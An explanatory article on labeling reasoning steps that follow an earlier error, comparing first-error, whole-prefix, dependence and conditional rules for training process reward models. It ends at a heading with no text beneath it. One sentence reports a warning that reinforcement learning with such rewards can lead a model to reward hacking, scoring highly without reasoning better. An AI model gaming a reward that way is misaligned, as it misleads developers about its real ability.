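# Labeling reasoning steps that follow an earlier error: conditional and absolute correctness

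## What a step label says, and why an earlier error makes it ambiguous

A reasoning chain is a solution written as a sequence of steps, each of which may use the steps before it. Large language models produce such chains when they work through problems in mathematics, logic or science. Researchers label each step, usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, to train and test verifiers. A verifier, or judge, is any model or person that decides whether a step is correct. The labels are easy to assign if the chain has no mistakes. After a mistake, a later step can have correct arithmetic and still produce a wrong number, so the labeler has to choose whether to record that the arithmetic is right or that the number is wrong.

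A shopping problem is enough to show the difficulty. A customer buys 2 notebooks at £5 each, 4 pens at £3 each and 3 rulers at £2 each, and pays with £40. How much change is due? A model answers in seven steps:

1. The notebooks cost £10.
2. The pens cost £14.
3. The rulers cost £6.
4. The total is £30.
5. The change is £10.
6. Recheck: the pens cost £12, so the total is £28.
7. The change is £12.

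Step 2 is the first error, meaning the earliest step that is itself mistaken, because four pens at £3 cost £12. Step 1 therefore gets a 1 and step 2 gets a 0, and neither label is controversial. Steps 3 to 7 are harder to label. Step 3 correctly gives the cost of the rulers as £6, which doesn't depend on the cost of the pens. Step 4 adds 10, 14 and 6 correctly but gets the wrong total because the 14 comes from step 2. Step 5 subtracts correctly but uses that total, so it gives the wrong change. Step 6 repairs the mistake, and step 7 reaches the right answer, although the chain leading to it contains a false statement.

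People who build these datasets know about the problem. A footnote in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) says that the meaning of a step's correctness "may become ambiguous" after the first error. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) says the correctness of later steps is "genuinely difficult" to define.

### Four rules and the labels they give

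Four labeling rules are in use or on offer. Applied to the shopping chain, they give these labels:

| Step | First-error cutoff | Whole-prefix rule | Dependence rule | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notebooks £10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Pens £14 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Rulers £6 | no label | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Total £30 | no label | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5. Change £10 | no label | 0 | 0 | 1 |
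| 6. Recheck: pens £12, total £28 | no label | 0 | 1 | ? |
| 7. Change £12 | no label | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under the **first-error cutoff**, the annotator labels every step up to and including the first error and leaves the rest blank. The best-known dataset of this kind is PRM800K, which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). It has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems, and for roughly 95% of the dataset, labeling ended at the first negative step. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* points out that the labels for a solution are then either all ones or a row of ones with a single zero at the end.

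The **whole-prefix rule** labels each step according to the whole chain so far, so every step after an error counts as wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines correctness for a prefix, which is the problem plus all steps up to a given point. A longer prefix contains everything in the shorter one, so a prefix that has gone wrong stays wrong. (The paper writes 1 for an error and 0 for none, the reverse of the table.) *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) describes a mechanical version in which a parser finds the first mistake in a model's answer, and that segment and all later ones get a negative label. Under this rule, the correct price of the rulers gets a 0, and so does the correct final answer. Jia and colleagues state their definition for chains without self-correction. For chains with self-correction, they propose removing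 retracted content before judging, which could turn steps 6 and 7 back to 1. The table shows the rule without this removal.

Under the **dependence rule**, a later step is wrong only if it builds on the error, and only until the chain corrects the error. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) gives two instructions to the model that labels its data. A step that builds on earlier mistakes, and neither corrects them nor starts a new approach, is incorrect. A step that corrects the mistake, or starts a new approach free of errors, is correct. These instructions settle steps 4 to 7, but neither covers step 3, because pricing the rulers does not build on the pens, does not correct them, and is hardly a new approach. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, counts a later step with no new mistake as correct if it does not adopt the earlier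 error as a "load-bearing premise", or if it corrects or abandons that error, so step 3 is correct under its rule.

Under the **conditional rule**, a step is correct if it follows from the premises it was given, even if they are false. A total of £30 is correct given pens at £14, and change of £10 is correct given a total of £30.

The same seven steps get six zeros under the whole-prefix rule, three under the dependence rule, and one under the conditional rule, which leaves one step open. The first-error cutoff also gives one zero, but it labels only two steps. Only the conditional rule gives steps 4 and 5 a 1. Step 3 inherits no mistake, yet the whole-prefix rule, unlike the others, gives it a 0, so it is inaccurate to describe that rule as being about inherited mistakes.

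### Valid steps and sound steps

Logicians have separate words for the two things a label might record. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. In its example, every toaster is made of gold and anything made of gold is a time machine, so every toaster is a time machine. This argument is valid but unsound, because its premises are false.

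Like the toaster argument, step 4 is valid but has a false premise. If the pens did cost £14, the total would have to be £30. The premises of step 2 (four pens, £3 each) are true, but £14 does not follow from them.

Conditional correctness is validity applied to one step at a time. Absolute correctness is close to soundness, because it requires a step to be sound in itself and to rest on no earlier error. In the table, the conditional column corresponds to conditional correctness and the dependence column to absolute correctness. The whole-prefix column corresponds to neither for single steps because it labels the chain, so step 3 gets a 0 even though it is both valid and sound.

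The distinction between valid and sound also explains why labels become ambiguous only after the first error. Up to that point every premise is true, because the problem stipulates its facts and each earlier step is correct. A valid step from true premises is also sound, so the two standards can disagree only once later steps can use a false statement.

Logic doesn't fit labeling perfectly, though. Stanford University's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* explains that logicians call arguments valid or invalid, but a step is partly an argument and partly a statement. "The total is £30" is false as a statement but valid as an inference.

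The statement can also be true when the argument is bad. Suppose the chain had mispriced the rulers at £4 as well as the pens at £14. The two errors cancel, so the total, 10 + 14 + 4 = 28, is what the customer owes. A judge who compares that step with an answer key would pass it. Jia and colleagues define a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. Read literally, that definition would also allow the step, and only their labeling of whole prefixes catches the problem. Under absolute correctness the step fails because it rests on two mistakes.

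Step 6 has a question mark in the table because it is unclear which premises the step was "given". If they are the prices in the problem and the sound results of steps 1 and 3, then £28 follows. If they include step 2, then step 6 contradicts one of its own premises. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that some work requires earlier steps to entail the new one, while other work requires only that the new step not contradict them.

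Once the chain says that four pens at £3 each cost £14, its premises contradict ordinary arithmetic. Under the encyclopedia's definition of validity, any conclusion then follows, including change of £1,000. The conditional rule therefore works only if the annotator judges each step against just the premises it uses. This is easy for steps 4 and 5, but the rule as usually worded does not determine the label for a step meant to overturn an earlier one.

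Writing on AI tends to blur the two terms. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, defines *validity* as whether a written-out chain is "a sound line of reasoning", which combines the two. Lee and Hockenmaier report that work on factual and commonsense questions usually defines a valid step by entailment, and work on mathematics by correctness, and they call the field's criteria highly unstandardized. Sometimes a single instruction includes both standards. The labeling prompt in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) directs the judge to check whether a step is mathematically valid "on its own", and then whether it is consistent with established ground truth and with the previous steps. Step 4 is consistent with the previous steps but not with the ground truth, so a judge who follows that prompt could defend either label. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "correct"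 in a dataset's description which standard its labels follow.

### What a process reward model does with the labels

Most step labels are used to train a process reward model (PRM), a kind of verifier that scores each step of a reasoning chain. An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole solution. Developers usually build a PRM by taking an existing language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a small classifier, as *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* describes. At the end of each step, the classifier outputs a probability that the step is correct. Lightman and colleagues instead kept the word-predicting layer and trained the model to produce the label as a single token after each step. In both cases, the input for a step is the problem and everything through that step, so when a PRM scores step 4, its input includes "The pens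 cost £14".

Training uses an ordinary classification loss, which *SPARE* (2025), a method for labeling steps automatically, writes out in full. With yₜ for the label of step t and pₜ for the model's probability that the step is correct, it is

L = −Σₜ [ yₜ log pₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − pₜ) ]

Suppose a PRM gives step 4 a probability of 0.9. If the label is 1, the step adds about 0.11 to the loss. If the label is 0, it adds about 2.30, and training pushes the probability down sharply. Under the first-error cutoff, the step has no label and adds nothing. Gadetsky and colleagues write the loss for that case as the likelihood of the position of the first error, with no terms for later steps.

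Step labels are not always collected as binary. Lightman and colleagues let their labelers choose "neutral" for steps that were, for instance, technically valid but a poor suggestion, then counted neutral as positive when scoring solutions. Some PRMs learn something other than correctness. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025), for example, trains on the estimated chance that the chain will still reach the right answer from a given step.

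A trained PRM has three main uses. The simplest is choosing among finished solutions, often called best-of-N. A model writes many solutions to a problem, the PRM scores them all, and the one with the highest score is selected. With 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM that Lightman and colleagues trained picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 held-out competition problems. They scored each solution by the product of its step probabilities. Yang and colleagues and *SPARE* use the score of the last step instead. The scoring method matters a good deal for the shopping chain. Step 2 alone pulls the product towards zero under any of the four rules, while the last-step score depends on what the PRM learned about steps like step 7.

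A PRM can also guide the search for a solution before the chain is finished. Yang and colleagues sample several candidates for each next step and continue from the one with the highest score. Beam search keeps several partial chains and drops the lowest-scoring ones. The third use is reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. The PRM supplies a reward at every step, whereas checking the final answer supplies only one. Gadetsky and colleagues warn that this can lead to reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds patterns that the PRM scores highly but doesn't reason any better.

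Scores for steps after an error directly affect guided search and reinforcement learning, but the most common test of PRMs barely measures them. ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions, requires a verifier to name the first wrong step or declare the whole solution correct. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) follows the usual method of picking the first step whose score falls below 0.5. On the shopping chain, a PRM would pass if it gave step 1 a high score and step 2 a low one, regardless of its scores for the other five steps.

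## Stopping at the first error

Papers that leave steps after the first error unlabeled often cite Lightman and colleagues, who deliberately did the same when they trained a PRM on PRM800K. Neither of the two reasons they gave was that later steps are hard to judge.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" stops labeling at the first error partly to simplify its comparison of process supervision, in which a reward model learns from labels on individual steps, with outcome supervision, in which it learns only whether the whole solution is correct. For a correct solution, both provide the same information, because every step is correct. For an incorrect solution, both show that there is at least one mistake, but the step labels also show where the first one is. Labels on later steps would have given process supervision an even larger advantage.

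The other reason was to limit the labelers' work. Without an answer key, a labeler has to look for a solution's first mistake to decide whether the solution is correct, so reporting where the mistake is takes little extra work. Most PRM800K problems do have answers that are easy to check, but Lightman and colleagues expected this not to hold in more complex fields.

The experimental reason doesn't apply to most later projects, since a developer who wants the best possible PRM has no need to limit the information in the labels. The cost of labeling is a more general reason. In a small first phase of data collection, labelers rated several alternatives for each step, and the solution continued from one they had accepted. They spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions. In the second phase, a model wrote whole solutions in advance, and the task ended at the first negative step. Neither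 procedure required labelers to judge a step that follows an error.

Stopping early left more time for other solutions, and the choice of solutions matters. Lightman and colleagues picked solutions with wrong final answers that their current PRM rated highly, because the PRM must have misscored at least one step in each. In a smaller experiment, using a large PRM in place of human labelers, they estimated that this selection made labeling about 2.6 times as data-efficient. The cutoff still produced plenty of positive examples, since 74.1% of the labeled steps in the second phase were correct even though only 13.2% of the solutions ended correctly. If labels are expensive, there is a good case for labeling the early parts of many well-chosen solutions instead of every step of fewer solutions.

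### The argument from ambiguity

Later papers repeat the reason that *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives for stopping at the first error. The benchmark has 3,400 solutions to problems from grade-school to Olympiad level, and it tests verifiers only on the first error. The paper states that the correctness of later steps "may become ambiguous or debatable", because a derivation from a false premise can make sense and still be on the wrong path. In its example, a solution finds x = 2 when x should be 3, and then applies valid algebra to the 2. The paper cites Lightman and colleagues for this point, but they justified their cutoff by the comparison with outcome supervision and the cost of labeling.

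Zheng and colleagues also wanted a simple test. Verifiers produce different outputs (a PRM scores each step, while a general language model writes a critique), but all of them can identify one step as the first error.

In 2025, *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* adopted the cutoff, again on the grounds that correctness is hard to define for later steps, and applied the same reasoning when choosing which solutions to label. Its method trains a PRM with many small classifiers on top of one shared model. It sends a solution to a more expensive labeling model only if the classifiers have low confidence or disagree about a step up to the first predicted error. If the classifiers agreed with high confidence that step 1 of the shopping chain was right and step 2 wrong, the method would skip the solution, however uncertain they were about the recheck in step 6.

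Gadetsky and colleagues, who called later steps ambiguous in 2026, train a PRM without human labels. A language model rates how plausible each candidate position for the first error is, and the PRM learns from those ratings. Stopping at the first error keeps the number of candidates small. A solution with T steps has T + 1 possible answers (one for each step, and one for "no error"), but 2ᵀ possible patterns of right and wrong labels. The shopping chain has seven steps, so it has 8 possible answers and 128 possible patterns.

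However, "ambiguous" can mean several things, and some are much easier to fix than others.

An annotator's hesitation over a step may only mean that nobody has told them which rule to apply. In the example with x = 2, the algebra after the mistake is correct under the conditional rule, but under the dependence rule it is incorrect until the solution recovers x = 3. Neither verdict is hard to reach, and the same is true of the total and the change in steps 4 and 5 of the shopping chain. An annotator without a rule will hesitate over these steps, but one sentence in the instructions would settle how to label them.

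It may also mean that the annotator can't tell whether a step depends on the error. Suppose the shopping chain had continued after step 4 with "So £40 is enough." This is true whether the total is £28 or £30. The model may have compared £40 with its wrong total or with a rough estimate that never used the price of the pens. Under the dependence rule, the label depends on which comparison the model made, and the text doesn't show that. A more detailed instruction could set a default for such cases, but the annotator still wouldn't know how the model reached the step.

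Finally, a single step can mix good and bad parts. If steps 3 and 4 were one step ("The rulers cost £6, so the total is £30"), one label would have to cover a correct price and a wrong total. Shorter steps help. The problem can also arise in steps that don't follow an error. Zheng and colleagues found that some models wrote long paragraphs with several logical components, so they had a language model divide every solution again before the experts saw it. *AudioProcessBench* lists a similar limitation, that observations about a recording are often mixed with inferences from them.

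The strongest version of the ambiguity argument is that it is sometimes unclear whether a step depends on an earlier error. A written rule can't remove this ambiguity, which arises only once there is an error to depend on. But it is a problem for the dependence rule in particular. The whole-prefix rule would give "So £40 is enough" a 0 and the conditional rule would give it a 1, and neither requires the labeler to work out whether the step relied on the error.

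### How often annotators agree

If steps after the first error were too ambiguous to label, people who label every step should often disagree. Some benchmarks label every step and report agreement, but their figures aren't limited to the steps after the first error.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 traces of AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as search engines and command lines. Experts labeled all 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or incorrect, using a version of the dependence rule to reduce ambiguity. Two experts labeled each trace independently and gave the same label to 89.1% of the steps.

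Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Fan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.767, which implies a pₑ of about 53%. The experts' agreement was therefore about three-quarters of the way from chance to perfect.

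This is decent agreement, but it includes the easy steps before any error. If half of the steps came after an error, and the experts agreed on 97% of the other half, they would have agreed on only about 81% of the later steps. The actual agreement on later steps could be higher or lower.

Fan and colleagues also gave the experts official solutions, along with reference labels from three language models, because complex tasks had produced substantial ambiguity and lower consistency in pilot studies. They told the experts to check each step for themselves, and the final labels matched those of the models only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time, so the experts probably didn't copy them wholesale. But two experts who were unsure about the same step could still have relied on the same reference.

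*AudioProcessBench* reports a higher figure, over 95% agreement between two people on the positions of errors, but the sample was easy. Two AI models first labeled every trace, and the 95% comes from 200 traces drawn from those on which the models agreed about the correctness of every step and the type of every error. Traces on which the models disagreed were labeled separately by two human annotators, with a third to settle disputes. Those traces are more likely to contain ambiguous steps, so the 95% overstates agreement in general. Even in the easy sample, agreement on the type of error was lower, at over 85%.

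Finding the first error is also difficult. Zheng and colleagues used annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics. Three annotators checked each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same answer. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solutions that never reached three matching answers, which were about 30% of the total. Among the remaining solutions with an error, the first three annotators agreed on 66.7% of those from GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and 47.8% of those from Omni-MATH, the hardest set. For solutions without an error, they agreed on 95.9% and 80.1%, respectively.

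The 47.8% and 89.1% figures don't show that labeling every step is more reliable, because they measure agreement differently. The first is how often three people chose exactly the same position for the first error, and the second is the share of steps that two people labeled the same way. Suppose two annotators place the first error one step apart in a nine-step solution. They disagree about its position, but if they label every step and differ on only one, they agree on 89% of the steps.

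The figures show that the cutoff doesn't avoid disagreement, because experts often disagree about where the first error is. They also count against the claim that annotators with a written rule can't label later steps consistently. Later steps may still be somewhat harder to label than earlier ones. Neither of the benchmarks that label every step gives these figures separately for steps after an error, but anyone who has both annotators' labels for each step could calculate them.

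### What the cutoff leaves out

In the shopping chain, the cutoff leaves five of the seven steps unlabeled. Two of them, steps 4 and 5, carry the wrong price forward, and a developer might not need labels for them. The other three are the correct price of the rulers, the recheck that fixes the mistake, and the correct final answer. A PRM trained on such labels gets no examples of a model noticing its own error.

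Stopping at the first error can leave much of a typical solution unlabeled. Zheng and colleagues found that many errors come early. On the two hardest problem sets, a large share fell between the second and sixth steps, while solutions with errors averaged almost nine steps.

Some solutions that contain an error still reach the correct final answer. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% of those from GSM8K contained an error, as did 51.8% (259 of 500) of those from Omni-MATH. The model may have corrected itself, a later mistake may have canceled the earlier one, or the error may have been a missing justification that didn't affect the result. A developer would presumably want to reward the correction and penalize the lucky cancellation, but under the cutoff, the labels for both solutions end with a zero at the first error.

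Stopping at the first error is also difficult to reverse. When Zheng and colleagues compared their benchmark with PRM800K, they counted only 90 of PRM800K's test solutions as usable for finding errors in complete solutions, because those from the second phase all stop at the first error.

Stopping at the first error to save work still makes some sense now that language models do much of the labeling. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* estimates that labeling the data for two earlier PRMs took more than 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) and 2³² (about 4 billion) generated tokens. A model that has already read a solution could probably label the remaining steps with less computation than it would need to start on a new solution, but how much less is unclear.

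### One decisive error in agent traces

Researchers who study failed agent runs also often mark a single early step, because they want to know where to intervene.

Wang, Xie and Huo (2026), in *TrajAudit*, assembled 102 failed runs of coding agents and marked the "earliest decisive error" in each. They use a definition from earlier work, in which a step is decisive if replacing it with some other step, while leaving everything before it unchanged, would turn the failure into a success. The earliest decisive error is therefore not always the first error. The shopping chain ends with the right answer, so it has no decisive error. If it had stopped at step 5, the decisive error would be step 2.

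Taken literally, the definition is too broad. Even step 1 of the shortened chain would count as an error, because a model could replace "The notebooks cost £10" with a complete and correct solution. The annotation guidelines prevent this by counting a step as an error only if the agent has settled on a flawed direction at that step.

Two annotators working independently reached a kappa of 0.78 on the position of the decisive error. The annotators then corrected the marked step in 30 randomly chosen runs and let the agent continue, a test with no equivalent in the mathematics datasets. All 30 runs succeeded. This is good evidence that the marked steps mattered, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove each was the only cause of the failure.

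Of 364 otherwise suitable runs, they had also kept only the 102 that failed exactly one test, because several failed tests may reflect several separate mistakes, which a single label would fit badly. The agreement figure therefore describes the 28% of runs in which a single decisive error was easiest to identify.

In *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), annotators worked backward from the failed test. They found the step that produced the failure, then the earlier decision that led to it, and continued until they reached a step with no error before it. Li and colleagues call this the error-critical step and cite Lightman and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues for the idea. Two people annotated a random 15% of the runs, and their agreement on this step had a kappa of 0.73.

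Tracing a failure backward requires the annotator to decide, at each link, whether one step depends on another. If people could not judge this reliably, that might have justified stopping at the first error, but this method relies on the same judgment. The kappas of 0.78 and 0.73 for a single step are close to the 0.767 that Fan and colleagues report for every step. The tasks and labels differ too much for a ranking, but these figures don't suggest that people agree more easily on one decisive step than on a label for each.

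In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) deal with the uncertainty more openly. They marked one critical step in each of 1,243 failed runs by search agents, and added a range of acceptable positions because the exact step can be ambiguous. Their best automated auditor found the exact step in 44.9% of runs and chose a step within the range in 58.7%. Only one person annotated each run, so there is no figure for agreement between annotators.

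Their results also give the best practical argument for looking for one early error. In a separate test on different questions, they used the auditor, not human annotators, to predict the critical step in each failed run and draft specific advice on what to change. One agent recovered in 17.4% of cases when it resumed from the predicted step with that advice, compared with 9.4% when it simply started again. A generic hint at the same step helped in only 5.6% of cases, so the position alone was not enough. Labels on later steps would add little for this purpose, since the agent would redo those steps anyway.

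Losing the later steps matters more when training a verifier. Liang and colleagues calculate that 47.1% of the tokens the agents generated, and 45.4% of their tool calls, came after the critical error. The benchmark includes only failed runs, so none of this later work repaired the error, but some of it may have been sound.

Some annotation software also has annotators mark only the first error, but it then labels the later steps automatically. Potato's *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, the documentation for a labeling tool that cites PRM800K as its model, describes a default mode in which the annotator clicks only the first incorrect step. The software then marks all earlier steps correct, and marks that step and all later ones incorrect. The documentation recommends this mode to users who want speed and assume that an error is unrecoverable. The tool also has a separate mode for rating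 each step on its own merits.

The annotator's task is the same as in the second phase of PRM800K, but the data differ. Clicking step 2 of the shopping chain in Potato would label all seven steps according to the whole-prefix rule, although the annotator would have judged only the first two.

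## Marking every later step wrong

Potato's default mode marks every step after an error incorrect. This makes more sense if each label describes the chain so far, though it seems harsh if the label describes a single step. A chain that contains the error "The pens cost £14" still contains it after step 3, even if the price of the rulers in step 3 is correct.

This reading is older than PRM800K. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a PRM on solutions to GSM8K problems, labeling each step by whether "the steps so far are correct". Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. The researchers labeled all earlier steps correct, and that step and everything after it incorrect. The training set had 1,560 solutions and 9,856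 labels, about six per solution.

A step counted as a major mistake if it gave incorrect information, or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right solution. A true statement could therefore be a mistake if it led to a dead end. The definition allows for a model undoing an earlier step, but the labels don't reflect this. In the shopping chain, steps 6 and 7 would still get zeros even though step 6 undoes step 2.

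Annotators agreed on the first major mistake 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. This agreement is high, but Uesato and colleagues had screened the annotators carefully. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed a qualifying test, and the researchers later removed the data of four who disagreed with others too often. They calculated the 92% on the same problems they had used to identify those four, which they acknowledge biases it slightly upward.

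Agreement was weaker for solutions with correct final answers. On these, raters agreed 87% of the time about whether the whole solution was free of mistakes, but the kappa was only 0.34, which implies that chance alone would produce about 80% agreement. Uesato and colleagues suggest that errors are subtler when the final answer is correct. The shopping chain belongs to this group because it contains a mistake but reaches the correct answer.

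### Why the labels change only once

Jia and colleagues state the rule formally. Let yₜ be 1 if the first t steps contain an error and 0 if they don't (the reverse of the 1s and 0s used for the shopping chain so far). Then

yₜ₊₁ ≥ yₜ

because adding a step never removes an earlier one. The labels are monotone, meaning that they can switch from 0 to 1 but never back. For the shopping chain, they are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1.

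The position of the first error determines every label in the row, and the labels in turn show where the first error is. A whole-prefix dataset therefore needs no more human judgment than a first-error dataset. Jia and colleagues use this equivalence when they train a comparison model on PRM800K, marking every step from the first error onward as incorrect.

The whole-prefix rule also makes labeling easy to automate. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* introduces GSM-DC, a set of artificial word problems with distracting facts. A program generates each problem from a graph of quantities, so a parser can check a model's answer line by line. The parser splits the answer into segments at full stops and semicolons, then applies the rule. In one printed example, "so F = 2" is labeled negative, like the ruler step, even though it only repeats a number given in the problem.

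The same example shows what can happen if the parser misplaces the first error. The parser flagged a quantity as not required, but the problem's equations appear to depend on it, and the model calculated it correctly. If the parser was wrong, the rule then mislabeled several later segments that were correct. The first-error cutoff would have produced only one incorrect label.

A PRM trained on these labels still helped when the researchers used it to guide a small model's search on problems longer than any in the model's training data. In the best configuration, the share of solutions with every step correct rose from 18.6% to 24.2%. The researchers compared search with a PRM only to using no PRM, so the gain shows that the labels are useful but not that they are better than labels under another rule.

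### Learning the labels from final answers

Final answers are much easier to check than steps, and monotone labels offer a way to use final answers to learn which steps are correct. Uesato and colleagues had found a hint that this could work. They also trained an outcome-supervised model, labeling every step of a solution correct if the final answer was right and incorrect if it was wrong. The model's predictions matched the human prefix labels on 85% of steps, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspected that recognizing correct steps is easier for a model than working out the answer internally, and warned that the result might be specific to mathematics.

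Jia and colleagues build the idea into the training objective. If a chain is wrong exactly when at least one of its prefixes is wrong, the chain's label is the maximum of the prefix labels. This is a case of multiple instance learning, in which a model is trained on one label for each bag of items and must learn which items are responsible for it. Here the bag is the chain and the items are its prefixes.

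Jia and colleagues tried using the highest error probability among the prefixes as the prediction for the chain. This failed because the last prefix contains the entire solution, so a PRM can predict the chain's label from that prefix without using the others. Their PRM gave error probabilities near zero until the final step of incorrect solutions, where the probability jumped.

They replaced the maximum with a weighted average that favors prefixes with high error probabilities:

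p̂ = Σₜ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

Here pₜ is the error probability for the first t steps, and α is a temperature. The result is close to the maximum when α is low and close to the plain average when α is high.

Suppose the shopping chain stopped at step 5 with the wrong answer, £10. One PRM flags only the last step (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), while another gives the correct prefix labels (0, 1, 1, 1, 1). Taking the maximum gives 1 for both, so training doesn't favor the second. With α = 1, the weighted average is 0.40 for the first and 0.92 for the second. A PRM that flagged all five steps would score even higher on this chain but do badly on correct solutions that also begin with "The notebooks cost £10."

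Jia and colleagues prove that the true prefix labels minimize the expected loss if the temperature is low enough and correct prefixes don't occur almost exclusively in wrong solutions. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find this minimum. A low temperature also leaves much less pressure to flag any step but the last, because the two PRMs in the example then get similar scores (0.97 and 1.00 with α = 0.2).

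For their main experiment, they trained on about 445,000 solutions and kept only the labels for whether each final answer was right. They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench using an F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on solutions without. With a 3-billion-parameter model, their method scored 37.6, and the best of five other methods that use no human step labels scored 30.9. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 40.2 and 38.1.

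The larger model's lead is less secure than it looks, because the temperature was chosen using that model's results on one of the benchmark's four problem sets. On the other three, it averages about 37.3, against 36.2 for its closest rival, which is ahead on the two hardest. On Omni-MATH, the larger model located the first error in only 11.3% of the flawed solutions. The method was also slightly better at choosing among finished solutions, averaging 55.2% accuracy, against 54.2% for the next best PRM and 50.2% for a majority vote.

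It came closer to full step supervision when the chain labels were cleaner. On a dataset covering subjects such as law and physics, it reached an F1 of 46.0, compared with 49.5 for a PRM trained on every step label. In that test, however, a chain counted as wrong if annotators found any error in it, even if its final answer was correct.

Final answers are a noisier training signal. The shopping chain ends with the correct £12, so training on its final answer would lower the error probability of every prefix, including the one that ends with "The pens cost £14." To measure the effect of such noise, Jia and colleagues replaced up to 20% of a set of correct solutions with flawed ones that they still labeled correct. The F1 fell from 64.3 to 62.0. The loss was modest, but the noise could be much worse on hard problems, since Zheng and colleagues found errors in more than half of the Omni-MATH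 solutions with correct answers.

### A proof with a false line

The best argument for the whole-prefix rule is that a proof with a false line proves nothing, however good the other lines are. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, a model writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reaches the right number of face masks. A teacher wouldn't want to show that solution to a student. A developer who can sample many solutions can reject every one that contains a false statement and still have others to choose from. When Uesato and colleagues used their PRM to choose among 96 solutions per problem, 3.5% of the chosen solutions with correct answers contained a reasoning error, compared with 11.4% under majority voting.

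The rule is also easy to apply. Once a labeler has found the first error, there is nothing left to decide.

But a false line ruins a proof only if the conclusion relies on it. In the shopping chain, steps 1, 3, 6 and 7 form a complete and correct solution without steps 2, 4 and 5. A mathematician who found a false remark in a proof would check whether anything depended on it before rejecting the proof. The whole-prefix rule skips this check and treats every false line as if the conclusion depended on it.

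### The rulers and the recheck

In the shopping chain, the rule gives the correct price of the rulers the same label as the wrong price of the pens. Defenders can reply that the labels are meant to describe the chain so far, not single steps. Jia and colleagues also suggest measuring a step's contribution by comparing the error probability before and after it. If the probability barely changes at step 3, the step is neutral.

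I think this reply is right about the rulers, as long as people who use the labels read them that way.

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* describes each label as showing whether its segment is correct, but "so F = 2" is correct and gets a negative label.

The reply is weaker for the recheck in step 6. The chain still contains a false line at that point, so the 0 accurately describes the text, but a step that repeats the £14 would also get a 0. Uesato and colleagues explain that choosing steps by PRM score typically avoids new mistakes if the steps so far are correct. Once one of those steps is wrong, no next step can make them all correct, so the labels give no reason to prefer a correction to a repetition.

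Jia and colleagues propose handling self-correction with a reasoning graph that links each conclusion to the statements it follows from. A correction deletes the retracted part of the graph, so the recheck would remove the £14 and the results based on it. The labels are then monotone only while the graph grows. The paper presents this as a conceptual extension and doesn't test it.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* does train a PRM that allows for recovery. It tracks whether the reasoning so far has an unresolved error, and estimates two probabilities for each step: a break probability bₜ, that the step makes valid reasoning invalid, and a repair probability rₜ, that it makes invalid reasoning valid again. If vₜ is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step t, then

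vₜ = vₜ₋₁(1 − bₜ) + (1 − vₜ₋₁)rₜ

The shopping chain starts with a validity of 1. If step 2 has a break probability of 0.9, validity falls to 0.1, and it stays there through step 5 if those steps neither break nor repair anything. If step 6 has a repair probability of 0.8 and no chance of a new break, validity rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. If the repair probability were always zero, validity could never rise, as under the whole-prefix rule.

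The researchers tested that version too, and it scored lower on all four of their measures, by 0.8 percentage points when choosing among finished solutions, 1.3 on ProcessBench, 2.2 after reinforcement learning and 3.3 in beam search. This is some evidence against strictly monotone labels, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of how later steps are labeled. The step labels came from PRM800K, which has few labels after a first error, so the PRM had to learn about repairs mostly from final outcomes. If the PRM can't treat a mistake as repaired, then a solution that makes a mistake, fixes it and ends correctly creates a conflict in training, because the PRM can fit the correct outcome only by treating the mistake as a correct step. That conflict may explain some of the drop in scores.

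Even if repairs were allowed, step 3, which gives the price of the rulers, would still get a 0, because the model has not corrected its mistake about the pens by then.

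## Marking later steps wrong only if they depend on the error

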